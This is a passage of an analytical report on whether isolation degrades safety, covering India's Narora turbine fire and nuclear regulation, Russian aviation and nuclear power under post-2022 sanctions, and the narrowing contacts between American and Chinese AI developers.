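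A. Gopalakrishnan, who chaired the regulator from 1993 to 1996, said in Outlook India's *'Threat Of A Serious Nuclear Accident Is Real'* that GEC had sent corrected blade designs to BHEL, which urgently told the operator, the Nuclear Power Corporation, to replace the blades. Ramana and Kumar date GEC's message to 1989. The operator did nothing until after the fire.

The operator's chief safety engineer, M. Das, disagreed in Frontline's *An alarmist view on nuclear safety* (1999), an exchange of letters in an Indian magazine. He said GEC had recommended a first inspection after 20,000 hours of running, and the blades had failed after 16,000. He blamed swings in the electricity grid's frequency, which he said the operator could not control. Gopalakrishnan answered that GEC's figure was for turbines that vibrated little, and that the same grid made Narora's vibrate a lot. He thought the operator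 had shown an "unquestioning belief in a guideline".

Gopalakrishnan has the better argument, even if we accept his opponent's facts. The plant's operators knew the grid was unstable, so they had reason to inspect early. They also had a more specific warning. Nuclear Engineering International's *Dealing with turbine blade failures in India* describes metal rods that lace the long blades together and stiffen them. In July 1991 an inspection of Unit 1 found one rod missing, and engineers replaced it. In December 1992, after only 5,000 hours of operation, they found 30 rods missing or broken in Unit 2's turbine, and the first signs of cracks in a few blades. Unit 1's similar turbine had run for three times as many hours and was still running three months later.

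In tests in Britain after the fire, a blade naturally vibrated 112 times a second with all the rods in place, and 99 to 102 times a second without them. The turbine turned in step with the grid, about 50 times a second, so a disturbance that hit each blade twice per turn arrived about 100 times a second. That would make a blade without its rod resonate, so its vibrations would grow. If the grid drifted between 48 and 51 turns a second, the range the operator allowed after the fire, the disturbance would arrive 96 to 102 times a second, including the full 99 to 102 range.

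The cables were another known problem. A 1975 cable fire at Browns Ferry, in Alabama, led American plants to separate and protect their backup cables, and other countries followed. At Narora, the cables for all four backup power supplies ran through one duct with no fire-resistant barrier between them. India had already had a cable fire in 1985, which disabled four pumps at a Rajasthan reactor. AERB acknowledges that Narora had not fully followed its design reviewers' advice on routing the cables.

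Isolation therefore explains little about this accident, because the British warning and the American lesson had both arrived, and the most telling evidence was inside the plant. Turbine fires also happened in countries with every kind of foreign contact. In a written answer to the Parliament of India (1993), a minister listed cases at Salem in New Jersey, Vandellòs in Spain, Pickering in Canada and Maanshan in Taiwan.

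### A regulator that answered to the industry

Gopalakrishnan blamed the way India supervised its reactors. The regulator reported to the Atomic Energy Commission. The commission's chairman also ran the Department of Atomic Energy, which owned the plants, and the head of the company that operated them sat on the commission. By Gopalakrishnan's count, about 95 per cent of the people on the regulator's evaluation committees were on the department's payroll. He also wrote in Frontline's *Undermining Nuclear Safety* that the regulator had too few technical staff.

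In May 1994 about 130 tonnes of concrete fell from the inner dome of a containment building under construction at Kaiga, in southern India. Gopalakrishnan, who chaired India's nuclear regulator, appointed independent experts to investigate, and said that the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission wanted him to withdraw them. The regulator reported to the commission, an arrangement that resembles the Soviet weapons ministry supervising its own reactors, although India had held competitive elections for four decades.

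Indian democracy let people criticise the nuclear industry publicly. Gopalakrishnan could attack it in a national magazine, and the operator had to reply in print. At a reprocessing plant at Kalpakkam in 2003, a failed valve exposed six workers to high doses of radiation in an area with no radiation monitors. Management rejected a safety committee's advice to close the plant. When the staff union went on strike, managers transferred some of the organisers, and the union then gave the story to the press. Management then admitted that it was the worst radiation exposure in the Indian programme's history. Soviet trade unions could hardly have gone to the press, but the Indian union did so only after raising the problem inside the plant had failed.

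Public criticism did not always lead to repairs. India reviewed its plants within months of Three Mile Island and again after Chernobyl, so it took foreign accidents more seriously than the Soviet industry did. But when AERB reviewed the country's oldest plants in 1993, it found that experts in earlier reviews had already identified almost all the shortcomings, including missing emergency cooling systems. In 1995 Gopalakrishnan's staff listed more than 130 unresolved safety issues. The operator said 95 of these concerned its plants and it had dealt with 78 of them by 1999.

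India's nuclear establishment also remained confident. A former chairman of the country's Atomic Energy Commission put the chance of a nuclear accident in India at "one in infinity", which Ramana and Kumar (2014) used as the title of their paper. Semenov had been almost as confident about the RBMK's safety.

After the Narora fire, AERB had every similar turbine inspected and found cracks at the Madras plant. It made the operator modify the blades, separate the cables better and prepare for long blackouts, and it began its first regular inspections. But Ramana and Kumar found further blade failures, turbine vibrations and oil fires at Indian plants through the late 1990s.

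### What the trade ban cut off

India lost access to foreign hardware but kept many of its contacts with foreign engineers. It belonged to WANO from the start. According to an Indian parliamentary committee, membership provided a network for exchanging information, yearly performance figures, and visits to Indian plants by teams from Japan and Ukraine. Indian engineers also reviewed plants abroad. Canadian engineers from an association of heavy-water reactor owners visited Rajasthan. From 1984, India also received detailed reports of foreign incidents through the IAEA.

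The committee concluded that India "has not isolated itself", and it was largely right about India's contact with other countries. But it was repeating much of what the nuclear department had told it, and a year after the Narora fire it judged Indian plants to be as safe as those in any developed country.

The clearest benefit came from a Canadian accident. In 1983 a pressure tube at Pickering burst without leaking first, which undermined the assumption that a leak would give warning. Indian reactors used the same alloy in their tubes, so AERB's predecessor started a programme to inspect them. Indian engineers developed their own tools to sample the tubes and later replace them. The last two reactors with the old alloy ran for the equivalent of nearly 12 years at full power without a tube failing.

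WANO could not supply equipment. At Tarapur, on the west coast, India had two American reactors from the 1960s with parts that were hard to reach. In 1994 it asked the United States to help inspect these parts, and the Americans refused. Gopalakrishnan warned American officials that they would be morally responsible for an accident. They replied that India could always shut the reactors down, but India kept them running. The operator later said that it had inspected the parts with its own robots and found them safe, while Gopalakrishnan thought that inspectors had covered at most half of the places they could reach.

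In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of countries that control nuclear exports, exempted India from its export ban, although India has never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Atlantic Council notes that the group could in theory reverse this. India later invited foreign experts to review its regulator, AERB, as well as its plants, and AERB has acted on the findings of the 2015 and 2022 missions.

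## Russian aviation and nuclear power since 2022

Since February 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine and Western governments imposed sanctions, Russian airlines have been in much the same position as India's nuclear engineers were under the trade ban. By then Russian pilots and mechanics had flown and maintained Western aircraft for about two decades. If isolation by itself makes engineers less careful, the airlines' safety record should eventually get worse.

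### What the airlines lost

In April 2022 Russian airlines had 1,287 passenger aircraft, according to *Flying blind* (2023), an investigation by the exiled Russian newspaper Novaya Gazeta Europe. Of these, 817 were foreign-made, and they carried 95 per cent of the traffic. Sanctions cut them off from original parts, software updates and maintenance authorised by the manufacturers. The European Union also banned its insurers from covering them, and its aviation regulator suspended the certificates of Russian-built types such as the Superjet.

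Foreign companies owned about 700 of the aircraft and wanted them back. The Russian government let the airlines keep them and enter them on the Russian register. By mid-September 2022, 560 aircraft were on both the Russian and the Bermudian registers, according to The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet. The Russian regulator, Rosaviatsia, took over their supervision from Bermuda and automatically extended their airworthiness certificates to the end of the year, so for several months a valid certificate was little evidence of an aircraft's condition.

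International law allows an aircraft only one registration at a time, because the country of registration has to make sure the aircraft is safe. In June 2022 the council of ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, told Russia to stop breaking this rule, according to Uniting Aviation's *The ICAO Council reviews dual registration of commercial aircraft by Russian Federation*. ICAO also declared a "significant safety concern" and gave Russia 90 days to resolve it. In September it marked Russia with a red flag on its public website.

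The flag concerned the validity of certificates and doesn't measure how dangerous it is to fly, but Novaya Gazeta Europe took it to mean that Russia was one of the four most dangerous countries to fly in, alongside Bhutan, Liberia and the Democratic Republic of Congo. The Russian government called the flag political in *ICAO Policies and Procedures for Assigning the Significant Safety Concern Status (SSC)* (2025), a paper for ICAO's assembly. ICAO had last inspected Russia in 2014 and 2015, when it scored 80.69 per cent and received no such warning. The paper also gives a Russian rate of 1.6 accidents per million departures for 2020 to 2024, against 2.0 for all ICAO members. But that average includes two years before the sanctions, so it could hide a later rise.

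In another paper for the same assembly, the Russian Federation (2025) complained that sanctions compromise flight safety. The two claims are compatible if the shortage of parts has reduced safety margins without yet causing more crashes. The industry news service ch-aviation reported that the assembly gave Russia no relief from sanctions and did not return it to ICAO's council. Russia remained a member of ICAO, so its officials could still attend meetings and receive new standards.

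### How they kept flying

Russian airlines began buying parts through intermediaries. Stolyarov and Lampert reported for Reuters that more than 700 jets, mostly Airbus and Boeing, depended on these imports. The government approved the use of off-brand parts in late 2022 and legalised stripping parts from other aircraft in 2023. One Aeroflot Airbus went to Iran for repair and was due to stay there for almost a year. Iranian mechanics have long worked under sanctions, but Iran's airliners were on average 28 years old, about twice the age of Russia's, and had far fewer electronics.

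These methods have not kept the whole fleet flying. Airlines retired 58 aircraft in 2024 because of accidents or because nobody could repair them, according to the regulator's figures reported in *Russian airlines lost 58 aircraft in one year* (Volokita, 2025). In June 2026 the Russian newspaper Kommersant found that 130 of the 673 aircraft at the 11 largest airlines were idle, according to *V Rusku je každé piate lietadlo uzemnené* (HNonline, 2026).

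The share of idle aircraft varies widely between airlines. The Moscow Times' *Fleet Groundings Mount at Several Russian Airlines as Sanctions Strain Maintenance* (2026) reports that the state-controlled Aeroflot Group kept most of its fleet flying, while nearly 30 per cent of the other large airlines' aircraft were idle. At S7, the largest private airline, the share was about 32 per cent, mostly because of engine problems. By October 2026 Russia was asking Vietnam to lend it aircraft with crews and maintenance, according to Euronews' *Russia asks Vietnam for planes as seized Western fleet falls apart* (2026).

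Russia's idle aircraft are some evidence that its airlines still refuse to fly planes they cannot repair, because an airline that had stopped caring about maintenance might ground fewer. But a jet without a working engine cannot fly, regardless of the airline's attitude to safety.

### Accidents and deaths

The Interstate Aviation Committee (IAC), the former Soviet republics' accident investigator, publishes yearly totals that include helicopters and small private aircraft. Air accidents killed at least 30 people in Russia every year from 2014 to 2021, according to Reuters' *Number of plane crash deaths in Russia hits decade low in 2023*, with a high of 128 in 2018. Accidents peaked at 52 in 2016, according to Interfax's *Russia sees lowest number of aviation incidents in 10 years in 2023*. The IAC's later figures come from TASS's *Over 60 people die in aviation accidents in Russia in 2024*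 and from a TASS report on 2025.

| Year | Accidents in Russia | Fatal accidents | Deaths | Airline traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | — | — | 24 | 13% below 2021 |
| 2023 | 21 | 11 | 20 | 105.4 million passengers |
| 2024 | 40 | 18 | 64 | About 111 million passengers |
| 2025 | 27 | 12 | 73 | 108.5 million passengers |

The IAC publishes each year's totals the following spring, so there is no total yet for 2026. Traffic has also stayed below its earlier level. Airlines operated about 966,000 flights in 2023, compared with 1.12 million in 2019.

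Deaths fell in the first two years of sanctions and then rose, but not above the range of the previous decade. Most of the deaths in 2025 came from one crash on 24 July, when an Antonov An-24 came down 15 kilometres short of Tynda, in the Russian Far East, killing all 48 people on board. Without it, 25 people would have died that year, about as many as in 2022.

Russian aviation had 157 deaths for about 325 million passengers from 2023 to 2025, or roughly 0.5 per million. The late Soviet rate, calculated on a similar basis, was about 1.3 per million. Both rates overstate the danger to airline passengers because they include deaths in helicopters and light aircraft.

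The IAC also leaves out deaths caused by deliberate interference. Its 2023 total excludes the ten people who died when the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin's aircraft crashed that August. For 2024 it counted 65 deaths in its region, one more than in Russia alone, so its total cannot include the 38 people who died that December when an Azerbaijan Airlines jet, damaged by Russian air defences, crashed in Kazakhstan. The war has made flying in the region more dangerous in ways unrelated to parts or isolation.

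### Smaller incidents

Most counts of smaller incidents have risen, but they differ widely. Novaya Gazeta Europe collected reports from news outlets, an aviation website and the IAC, and found more than 120 incidents on Russian airliners in the first eight months of 2023, compared with an average of 55 in the same months of 2018 to 2022. It later counted 161 by the end of November 2023 and 208 by the same date in 2024, according to UATV's *Russian airlines report record number of accidents in 2024*.

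Rosaviatsia, by contrast, reported 1.3 per cent fewer incidents in the first 11 months of 2023 than in the same period of 2022, according to Meduza's *Russian aviation authority says ‘incidents’ in Russia have decreased* (2023). Rosaviatsia had a motive to reassure passengers, and it had stopped publishing traffic statistics in 2022, which made its claims harder to check. But a count based on press reports rises when journalists pay more attention, and after the sanctions many were looking for trouble with Russian aircraft.

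Even independent counts of aviation incidents in 2022 differ. The Moscow Times' *Sanctioned Russian Aviation Sector Hit By Slew of Incidents in New Year* (2023) reports more than 130. Airport Technology's *Why have flight fatalities in Russia reached record highs* reports that Novaya Gazeta Europe counted at least 180 in 2023, more than double the previous year's number, which would put its 2022 total below 90.

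*Incidents Involving Russian Airliners Quadruple in 2025* (The Moscow Times, 2025) reports that Novaya Gazeta Europe found more than 800 malfunctions between January and late November 2025, against just over 200 a year earlier. This is the most alarming figure but probably the least reliable. The 2025 count used a monitoring channel and included faults that led to cancelled flights, which are a nuisance but also a sign that mechanics are checking. The 2024 count covered only incidents after takeoff, so some of the increase probably comes from a change in what the newspaper counted.

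JACDEC, a German company that tracks airline safety, used a more consistent definition, counting aircraft that weigh more than 5.7 tonnes or have at least 19 seats. *Is Flying in Russia as Deadly as it Seems* (Benson, 2025) reports that JACDEC has recorded an average of 66 incidents a year since 2022, a clear rise, while the number of aircraft destroyed has stayed about the same. JACDEC's chief executive, Jan-Arwed Richter, thought missing parts could explain part of the rise, "But not to an extent where aircraft actually crash." He also attributed some of it to better public sources.

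### Missing parts or changed habits

The types of aircraft involved suggest that a shortage of parts contributed to the incidents. In Novaya Gazeta Europe's data, foreign aircraft had never accounted for more than 40 per cent of a year's incidents, but they accounted for about 60 per cent in the first eight months of 2023. In 2024 incidents increased most for the Superjet, a Russian airliner with many Western parts, which had 56, as many as all the Boeings combined. A general decline in carefulness should also have affected aircraft without Western parts.

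There is some evidence of poor habits, but much of it predates the sanctions. In the Interstate Aviation Committee's *IAC has prepared a Report on State of Aviation Safety for 2025*, the investigators complained that accidents kept happening for the same reasons and that authorities failed to carry out their recommendations. In 2019, Riddle's *The Kremlin Has Its Own Plans for Russian Civil Aviation* had already criticised inspectors for punishing minor errors instead of preventing serious ones. Benson reports that the head of a flight safety company said in 2024 that airline workers were choosing not to report incidents. This may be a change in safety culture, but he gave no earlier figure for comparison.

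People blamed the Tynda crash on both causes. Investigators thought crew error had most likely caused it. Oleksandr Laneckij, an aviation consultant in Lithuania, told Benson that without sanctions an aircraft built in 1976 would probably have been out of service. But he said that many Siberian airports cannot take newer or larger jets, which was also true before 2022. Sanctions made the An-24 harder to replace, but Russian airlines had already failed to replace it when they could buy aircraft abroad.

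After the crash, Russian regulators grounded Angara Airlines, which operated the plane, and ordered inspections of 51 regional airlines. In the 1990s, Russian aviation had more foreign contact but weaker regulators, and many more people died in crashes. The two periods suggest that, at least over a few years, a working regulator matters more for passenger safety than foreign contact does.

The relaxed rules on aircraft parts changed practice, but they do not fit the drift explanation well, because Russian officials knew what they were giving up and have asked ICAO to help them get it back.

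Safety habits could still drift later. Pilots and mechanics who trained with Western partners are leaving for jobs abroad, and their replacements will learn from people who have had to improvise. Routine checks of flight recordings, which Soviet analysts pioneered, would be a good way to detect this. If crews departed from correct technique on a larger share of flights on all types of aircraft, including those with no shortage of parts, a change in habits would be a likelier cause than the shortages.

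Design may diverge sooner. Sanctions forced the manufacturer of the MC-21, a new Russian airliner, to replace its planned foreign engines and many foreign components with Russian ones (Roslyakov, 2026, *Russia Is Betting on the MC-21 to Reverse Its Aviation Decline*). The redesigned MC-21 will enter service without the European check that the Superjet went through. Roslyakov's industry sources said Russia had so far avoided a safety crisis, though they expected its fleet to keep shrinking.

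### What stayed open in nuclear power

Sanctions affected Russia's nuclear industry much less than its aviation industry. Russia makes its own reactors and fuel, so its plants need few Western parts, and several European countries depended on Russian fuel.

The clearest break was with Ukraine. Energoatom runs all of Ukraine's working nuclear power plants. On 31 March 2022 the governors of WANO, the operators' association, moved it from the Moscow centre to the Paris centre, according to Interfax's *World Association of Nuclear Operators transfers all Ukrainian NPPs to Paris Center* (2022). The closed Chernobyl plant is a separate organisation, and its transfer became permanent that July, according to Chornobyl NPP's *ChNPP changes its affiliation to the WANO Paris Centre* (2022). Espreso, a Ukrainian broadcaster, reported that the deciding reason was that the Moscow centre had not condemned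 Russian actions at Ukrainian plants.

Energoatom had begun to leave WANO's Moscow Centre before the invasion. In October 2019 it agreed with the Moscow and Paris centres that Paris would carry out all its peer reviews from 2022, according to World Nuclear News' *Energoatom to join WANO's Paris Centre from 2022*. The war led it to transfer fully to Paris.

WANO kept its Moscow centre open and did not expel the Russian operator, Rosenergoatom, so Russian plants could still receive reviewers and warnings about events elsewhere. But the Moscow centre lost its Ukrainian members, who run 15 reactors of the same VVER family and know its weaknesses from experience. The Ukrainians probably lost less by moving to the Paris centre, which also has people who know these reactors. The Paris centre's director, Satu Katajala, spent much of her career at Loviisa, the Finnish plant with Soviet reactors, according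 to WANO's *Paris Centre*.

Regulators broke off contact more quickly than operators. WENRA, an association of European nuclear regulators, did not invite its Russian and Belarusian colleagues to its meeting in April 2022.

Russia stayed in the IAEA and could still invite its review teams, but the war has dominated their relations. Russian troops seized Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, the largest in Europe, in March 2022. The IAEA has had staff there since that September, who can report dangers but have no power to make the troops leave. By late 2025 the plant had lost all outside electricity ten times and had to rely on diesel generators to cool its fuel. In August 2024, during fighting in Russia's Kursk region, the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, visited the Kursk plant and warned that its RBMK reactors had no containment to protect them from an attack.

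Foreign customers also continued to examine Russian designs. Finland cancelled a planned Russian reactor in May 2022, but Rosatom, the state nuclear company, went on building in Turkey, Bangladesh, Egypt, India and China. Its main export model, the VVER-1200, which Russia also builds at home, has a double containment and a device to catch a melted core. In August 2025 IAEA experts reviewed the first Russian-built plant in Bangladesh before it started up. The designers of the VVER-1200 therefore have to satisfy foreign buyers, which the designers of the RBMK did not.

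| Channel | Airlines | Nuclear operators |
|---|---|---|
| People | Foreign manufacturers withdrew their engineers, and some Russian pilots left for jobs abroad | WANO contacts continued, but without the Ukrainians in the Moscow centre |
| Documents | Boeing and Airbus stopped software updates, but ICAO's standards remained available | WANO's warnings and the IAEA's standards remained available |
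| Hardware and trade | Airlines could no longer buy Western aircraft or parts directly | Plants needed few Western parts, and reactor exports continued |
| Outside inspection | Foreign registries stopped supervising most leased aircraft | WANO could still review plants, and the IAEA could do so by invitation |

Since 2022, Russian aviation has lost far more foreign contact than Russian nuclear power, and it has had more measurable problems. Isolation could explain the difference, but so could the loss of foreign parts, because the airlines depended far more on foreign hardware. The nuclear record is not enough to tell which explanation is right, because serious reactor accidents are so rare that less than five years without one proves little.

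## How separate American and Chinese AI developers are

American and Chinese AI developers have gradually been losing contact since about 2018, though some links between them have grown stronger. Sanctions, by contrast, cut Russian airlines off from their Western suppliers within weeks. American and Chinese developers still read the same papers and use some of the same models, but they write fewer papers together, and since 2026 some of China's leading AI engineers have needed official permission to travel abroad.

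### People

Researchers born in China have long done much of the work at American AI laboratories. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, started from a sample of 675 authors whose papers NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, accepted in 2019. Of these, 100 had first degrees from China and were studying or working at American institutions. By 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere.

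Most of them stayed, even though from 2018 the American government restricted student visas and prosecuted some Chinese researchers. Many of those cases collapsed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42 per cent felt the government had racially profiled them. Late in 2025 there were still fewer than a third as many daily flights between the two countries as before the pandemic.

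The 87 who stayed are weaker evidence of contact than they seem, because people who settle permanently in the United States bring few habits back to China. The ten who returned probably did more to connect the two communities, since they took tacit knowledge with them. One of them, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and in 2023 founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. More recently, Yao Shunyu, a researcher at OpenAI, became chief AI scientist at the Chinese firm Tencent, according to KrASIA.

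Fewer young Chinese researchers now seem to be moving to the United States. Between the 2019 and 2022 conferences, the share of sampled authors with Chinese first degrees rose from 29 per cent to nearly half. The share working at American institutions fell from 59 to 42 per cent, while the share at Chinese institutions rose from 11 to 28 per cent. A professor at an American public university told The Wire China (*The AI Science Separation*, 2026) that applicants from the two most prestigious Chinese universities had become very hard to find. Visas are part of the reason, but researchers can also now do leading work without leaving China.

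China has also tightened its limits on who may leave. In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed approval before going abroad, a control Beijing had previously kept mostly for state companies and sensitive research. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of Bloomberg's reporting, says that by late September the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips. It adds that this is not a blanket ban and that outsiders do not know how many families it covers. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reported that, under separate rules in force since 15 September, the authorities can stop citizens from leaving if they endanger "industrial or technological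 security".

The controls may discourage people from leaving China, and they may also make someone in Yang's position hesitate to return. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the same reporting, says ambitious engineers may have to choose early in their careers between staying in China and going abroad.

Conferences still bring many people from both groups together, but in 2026 an administrative mistake damaged the most important one, NeurIPS. On 23 March its organisers published a handbook that barred institutions under American sanctions and linked to a government database listing dozens of Chinese entities. NeurIPS (2026) later explained that the database covered far more restrictions than the law required the conference to apply. The organisers withdrew the rule after four days and apologised.

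By then the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), a national scientific body, had ended funding for scholars to attend that year's conference (*Statement*, 2026) and stopped counting its papers as achievements when assessing scientists' work. It did not change its position after the apology. One Chinese scientist told The Wire China that many of his peers had decided not to submit papers because they feared it would look politically incorrect and hurt their careers.

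Both sides had a lot to lose. Praas, Balland and colleagues (2025) found that China became the largest contributor of papers to NeurIPS in 2025. AI World, the project that published their count, has since adopted a more robust way of identifying authors' institutions, so the trend is more certain than the exact ranking. The foundation that runs the conference is in San Diego, so it has to obey American sanctions law however many papers come from China.

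### Papers, code and test software

Counts of joint papers seem to conflict. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that American and Chinese researchers work together more than researchers from any other two countries. In AI safety, China became American researchers' most frequent foreign partner in 2017, though most American safety papers have no foreign author. Yet according to *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026), the two countries collaborated less than expected between 2000 and 2021, and the shortfall grew.

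Both findings can be true because the two countries are so large. Suppose every paper had two authors, drawn at random from the world's researchers:

- If 30 per cent of researchers were American and 30 per cent Chinese, 2 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 18 per cent of papers would have one author from each country.
- For two countries with 5 per cent each, the figure would be 2 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.5 per cent.

If Americans and Chinese wrote 9 per cent of papers together, they would easily be the most common pair, but they would be collaborating only half as much as you would expect from their numbers.

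The rapid growth of joint AI research between the United States and China ended around 2019. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney, who analysed 1.4 million publications, told The Wire China that Chinese-American partnership in AI peaked that year. Stanford University's AI Index, cited in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026), counted roughly four times as many joint AI publications in 2021 as in 2010, but an increase of only 2.1 per cent from 2020 to 2021. The paper links a fall in international co-authorship in machine learning between 2020 and 2024 to less collaboration between China and the United States.

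Researchers can still learn from papers they did not help to write. The host of the American podcast The Cognitive Revolution points out in *Chinese AI* that Chinese laboratories publish many of their methods at international conferences, generally in English. Developers in both countries have also built on some of the same methods, such as deep residual networks. A team at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing introduced these in 2015, making it practical to train networks with many more layers.

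Safety researchers now share test software as well. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a study of the severe risks posed by more than 20 Chinese and foreign models. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that the laboratory used Inspect, a program for running safety tests that the British government's AI Security Institute had written and released. Researchers who adopt such a program take on some of its developers' assumptions about what to test and how to score it, and can more easily compare their results with the developers' own. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American company Anthropic, noted that the Shanghai laboratory had moved closer to British and American evaluators in the risks it studied and the methods it used.

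This is strong evidence that one laboratory was in touch with foreign practice, but much weaker evidence about commercial developers, who may test their models differently. Politics also affects these exchanges. In March 2025 the American government put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a centre of Chinese safety discussions, on its Entity List, which bars American organisations from trading with the academy or transferring technology to it. The listing permits non-commercial contact, but the limits are unclear, so a cautious university lawyer may advise against any contact.

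Private dialogues have continued anyway. In *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, a prize essay from China Focus, Yaqi Li counts twelve rounds of talks since 2019 between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing. The talks produced a glossary with parallel American and Chinese definitions of AI terms, last updated in January 2026. Li argues that these contacts survived the political freeze because private foundations paid for them and they didn't need government approval. Strict travel controls could make that approval necessary for Chinese participants.

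### Chips, services and open weights

The United States has restricted hardware more than any other link between American and Chinese developers. Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips, and most of the best come from the American firm Nvidia. In October 2022 the American government restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China, and it tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. Nvidia responded with weaker versions that complied, and DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on one of them, the H800.

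In August 2025 the American government agreed to license certain chip sales to China if Nvidia and its rival AMD handed over 15 per cent of the revenue. China then declined to buy the Nvidia chip this covered, the H20. Chinese officials had wanted companies to use domestic chips, so those companies might have bought few American chips even if Washington had lifted its controls.

American companies have closed their services to Chinese users as well. OpenAI blocked access to its models from mainland China in July 2024, and in September 2025 Anthropic barred companies with majority Chinese owners, wherever they were based. According to InternetUA, China's internet regulator was checking in September 2026 whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had nevertheless passed their users' requests on to Anthropic's model, Claude. Beijing has also blocked deals, and it made the American company Meta undo its $2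 billion purchase of Manus, a Chinese AI company.

Finished models move more freely, mostly because Chinese companies publish the trained parameters of theirs, known as open weights, so that anyone can run or alter the models. Alibaba released more than 100 open models in its Qwen 2.5 family in 2024, and by late 2025 many American start-ups were building products on Qwen or Kimi because they were good and cheap. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that Chinese and American researchers used Chinese open models at broadly similar rates. American company researchers mention these models in their papers, but the models hardly appear in American patents. Lawyers may prefer not to name a Chinese model in a legal document, in which case patents understate how much American firms use them.

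Jin and colleagues also ask whether the chip controls pushed China towards openness. They counted forks, the copies of a software project that developers make to change it. Around the main American policy steps, the average project linked to China gained an extra 0.143 forks a week, and the average American one gained an extra 0.012. The difference fits their explanation, but it could have other causes. Interest in language models rose sharply after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a month after the first controls, and Chinese developers who could not easily use ChatGPT had more reason to work on open models.

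Open weights are an unusual export because the recipient cannot demand changes. Finland could demand them in the plant it ordered for Loviisa, but an American start-up that downloads Kimi has no contract with Moonshot. The start-up can, however, run any tests it likes on the model, which no foreign engineer could do with an RBMK.

### Outside inspection

No organisation is publicly known to have inspected AI developers in both countries from the inside, as WANO's teams inspect nuclear plants. There were no such inspections in 2018 either. Chinese regulators require tests of AI products before companies offer them to the public, but these government tests don't connect Chinese companies with foreign developers.

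The Shanghai study covered foreign models as well as Chinese ones, and people anywhere can test a model with open weights. Such tests show how a finished model behaves, but a visiting reviewer would ask what went wrong in training and what happened when an employee raised a concern, and the tests cannot show either.

### Compared with the Soviet Union in the 1970s

| Channel | Soviet and American reactor engineers, 1970s | Chinese and American AI developers, 2026 | Change since 2018 |
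|---|---|---|---|
| People | Official visits to selected sites; Soviet citizens needed permission to travel | Many Chinese researchers work in the United States; some leading staff in China need permission to travel | Narrower, especially in 2026 |
| Documents | Translated journals and conference papers, with little about failures | Papers in English, shared code and some shared safety tests | Fewer joint papers, more shared tests |
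| Hardware and trade | VVERs sold to Finland and Soviet allies, no RBMKs sold abroad | Limits on chips and American services; Chinese open weights freely available | Narrower for chips and services, wider for models |
| Outside inspection | None | None that covers both countries | Unchanged |

The American and Chinese AI communities are much less isolated from each other than the reactor engineers were, mainly because documents and open model weights pass between them. The closest similarity to the Soviet Union is in travel, since a Chinese start-up founder may now need permission to go abroad, as a Soviet mathematician did. As far as outsiders can tell, most Chinese researchers do not need it.

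In the 1970s the Soviet side kept its designs from visitors, but in AI the American side is the more secretive one. American engineers can download and study leading Chinese models, while Chinese engineers can at most send questions to the leading American ones, which often breaks the companies' rules.

### Two technical systems or one

Zhang sees global research networks dividing into one cluster around China and another around the United States, and events in 2026 support her view. After the dispute over NeurIPS, Chinese scientific bodies asked the organisers of domestic conferences how they could become more competitive. If those conferences do, young Chinese researchers will have less reason to publish abroad. Mengye Ren of New York University, who worked on NeurIPS 2025, said that people worry about whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university.

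After interviewing Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, the host of The Cognitive Revolution argues instead that companies in both countries use much the same model architectures and training methods, and that their safety researchers worry about the same dangers. He admits he has never been to China, and Tse's work depends on cooperation between the two sides. But the technical similarity is real, and anyone can check it in published papers and model weights.

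Similar technology is poor evidence of contact, though, because copying can also make designs alike, as it probably did with the first Soviet graphite reactors. In 2026 each government accused the other side of stealing the capabilities of its AI models. A company that trains a model on the answers of a rival's model may end up with a similar one without learning why the rival abandoned an earlier version.

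*Divergence without divorce*, an opinion article by the Chinese scholars Chen and Chen (2025) in the state newspaper China Daily, describes the AI world as "splintering unevenly", with more separation in frontier research than in shared standards. It puts most of the blame on Washington, which is harder to argue since Beijing tightened its travel controls, but its description still fits the evidence better than either of the simpler views. It is too early to expect the recent steps to have changed engineers' habits, because most of today's senior researchers trained before 2018. Soviet mathematicians, by comparison, had several decades to develop separately.

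### Secrecy inside each country

Some of the barriers that matter most for safety are between companies in the same country. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their main models secret, and competition gives each a reason to hide its training methods from the other. Personal ties partly make up for this. The host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution describes a cluster of people around San Francisco who have known one another for years and read the same things, and engineers there often change employers. China's developers are spread over several cities, including Beijing, Shanghai, Hangzhou and Shenzhen, but Chinese companies publish more than American ones.

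Unreleased models are harder for outsiders to learn about. Companies train, test and often use a model themselves before they offer it to the public, and they never release some versions. If staff find a new kind of failure in one of these models, engineers at other companies will hear of it only if the company decides to tell them. Open weights do not solve this, since a Chinese company that publishes its finished model usually keeps its failed training runs private. Operators at other Soviet reactors were in a similar position after the Leningrad accident of 1975.

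## How American and Chinese AI differ in risk tolerance, incident reporting and design

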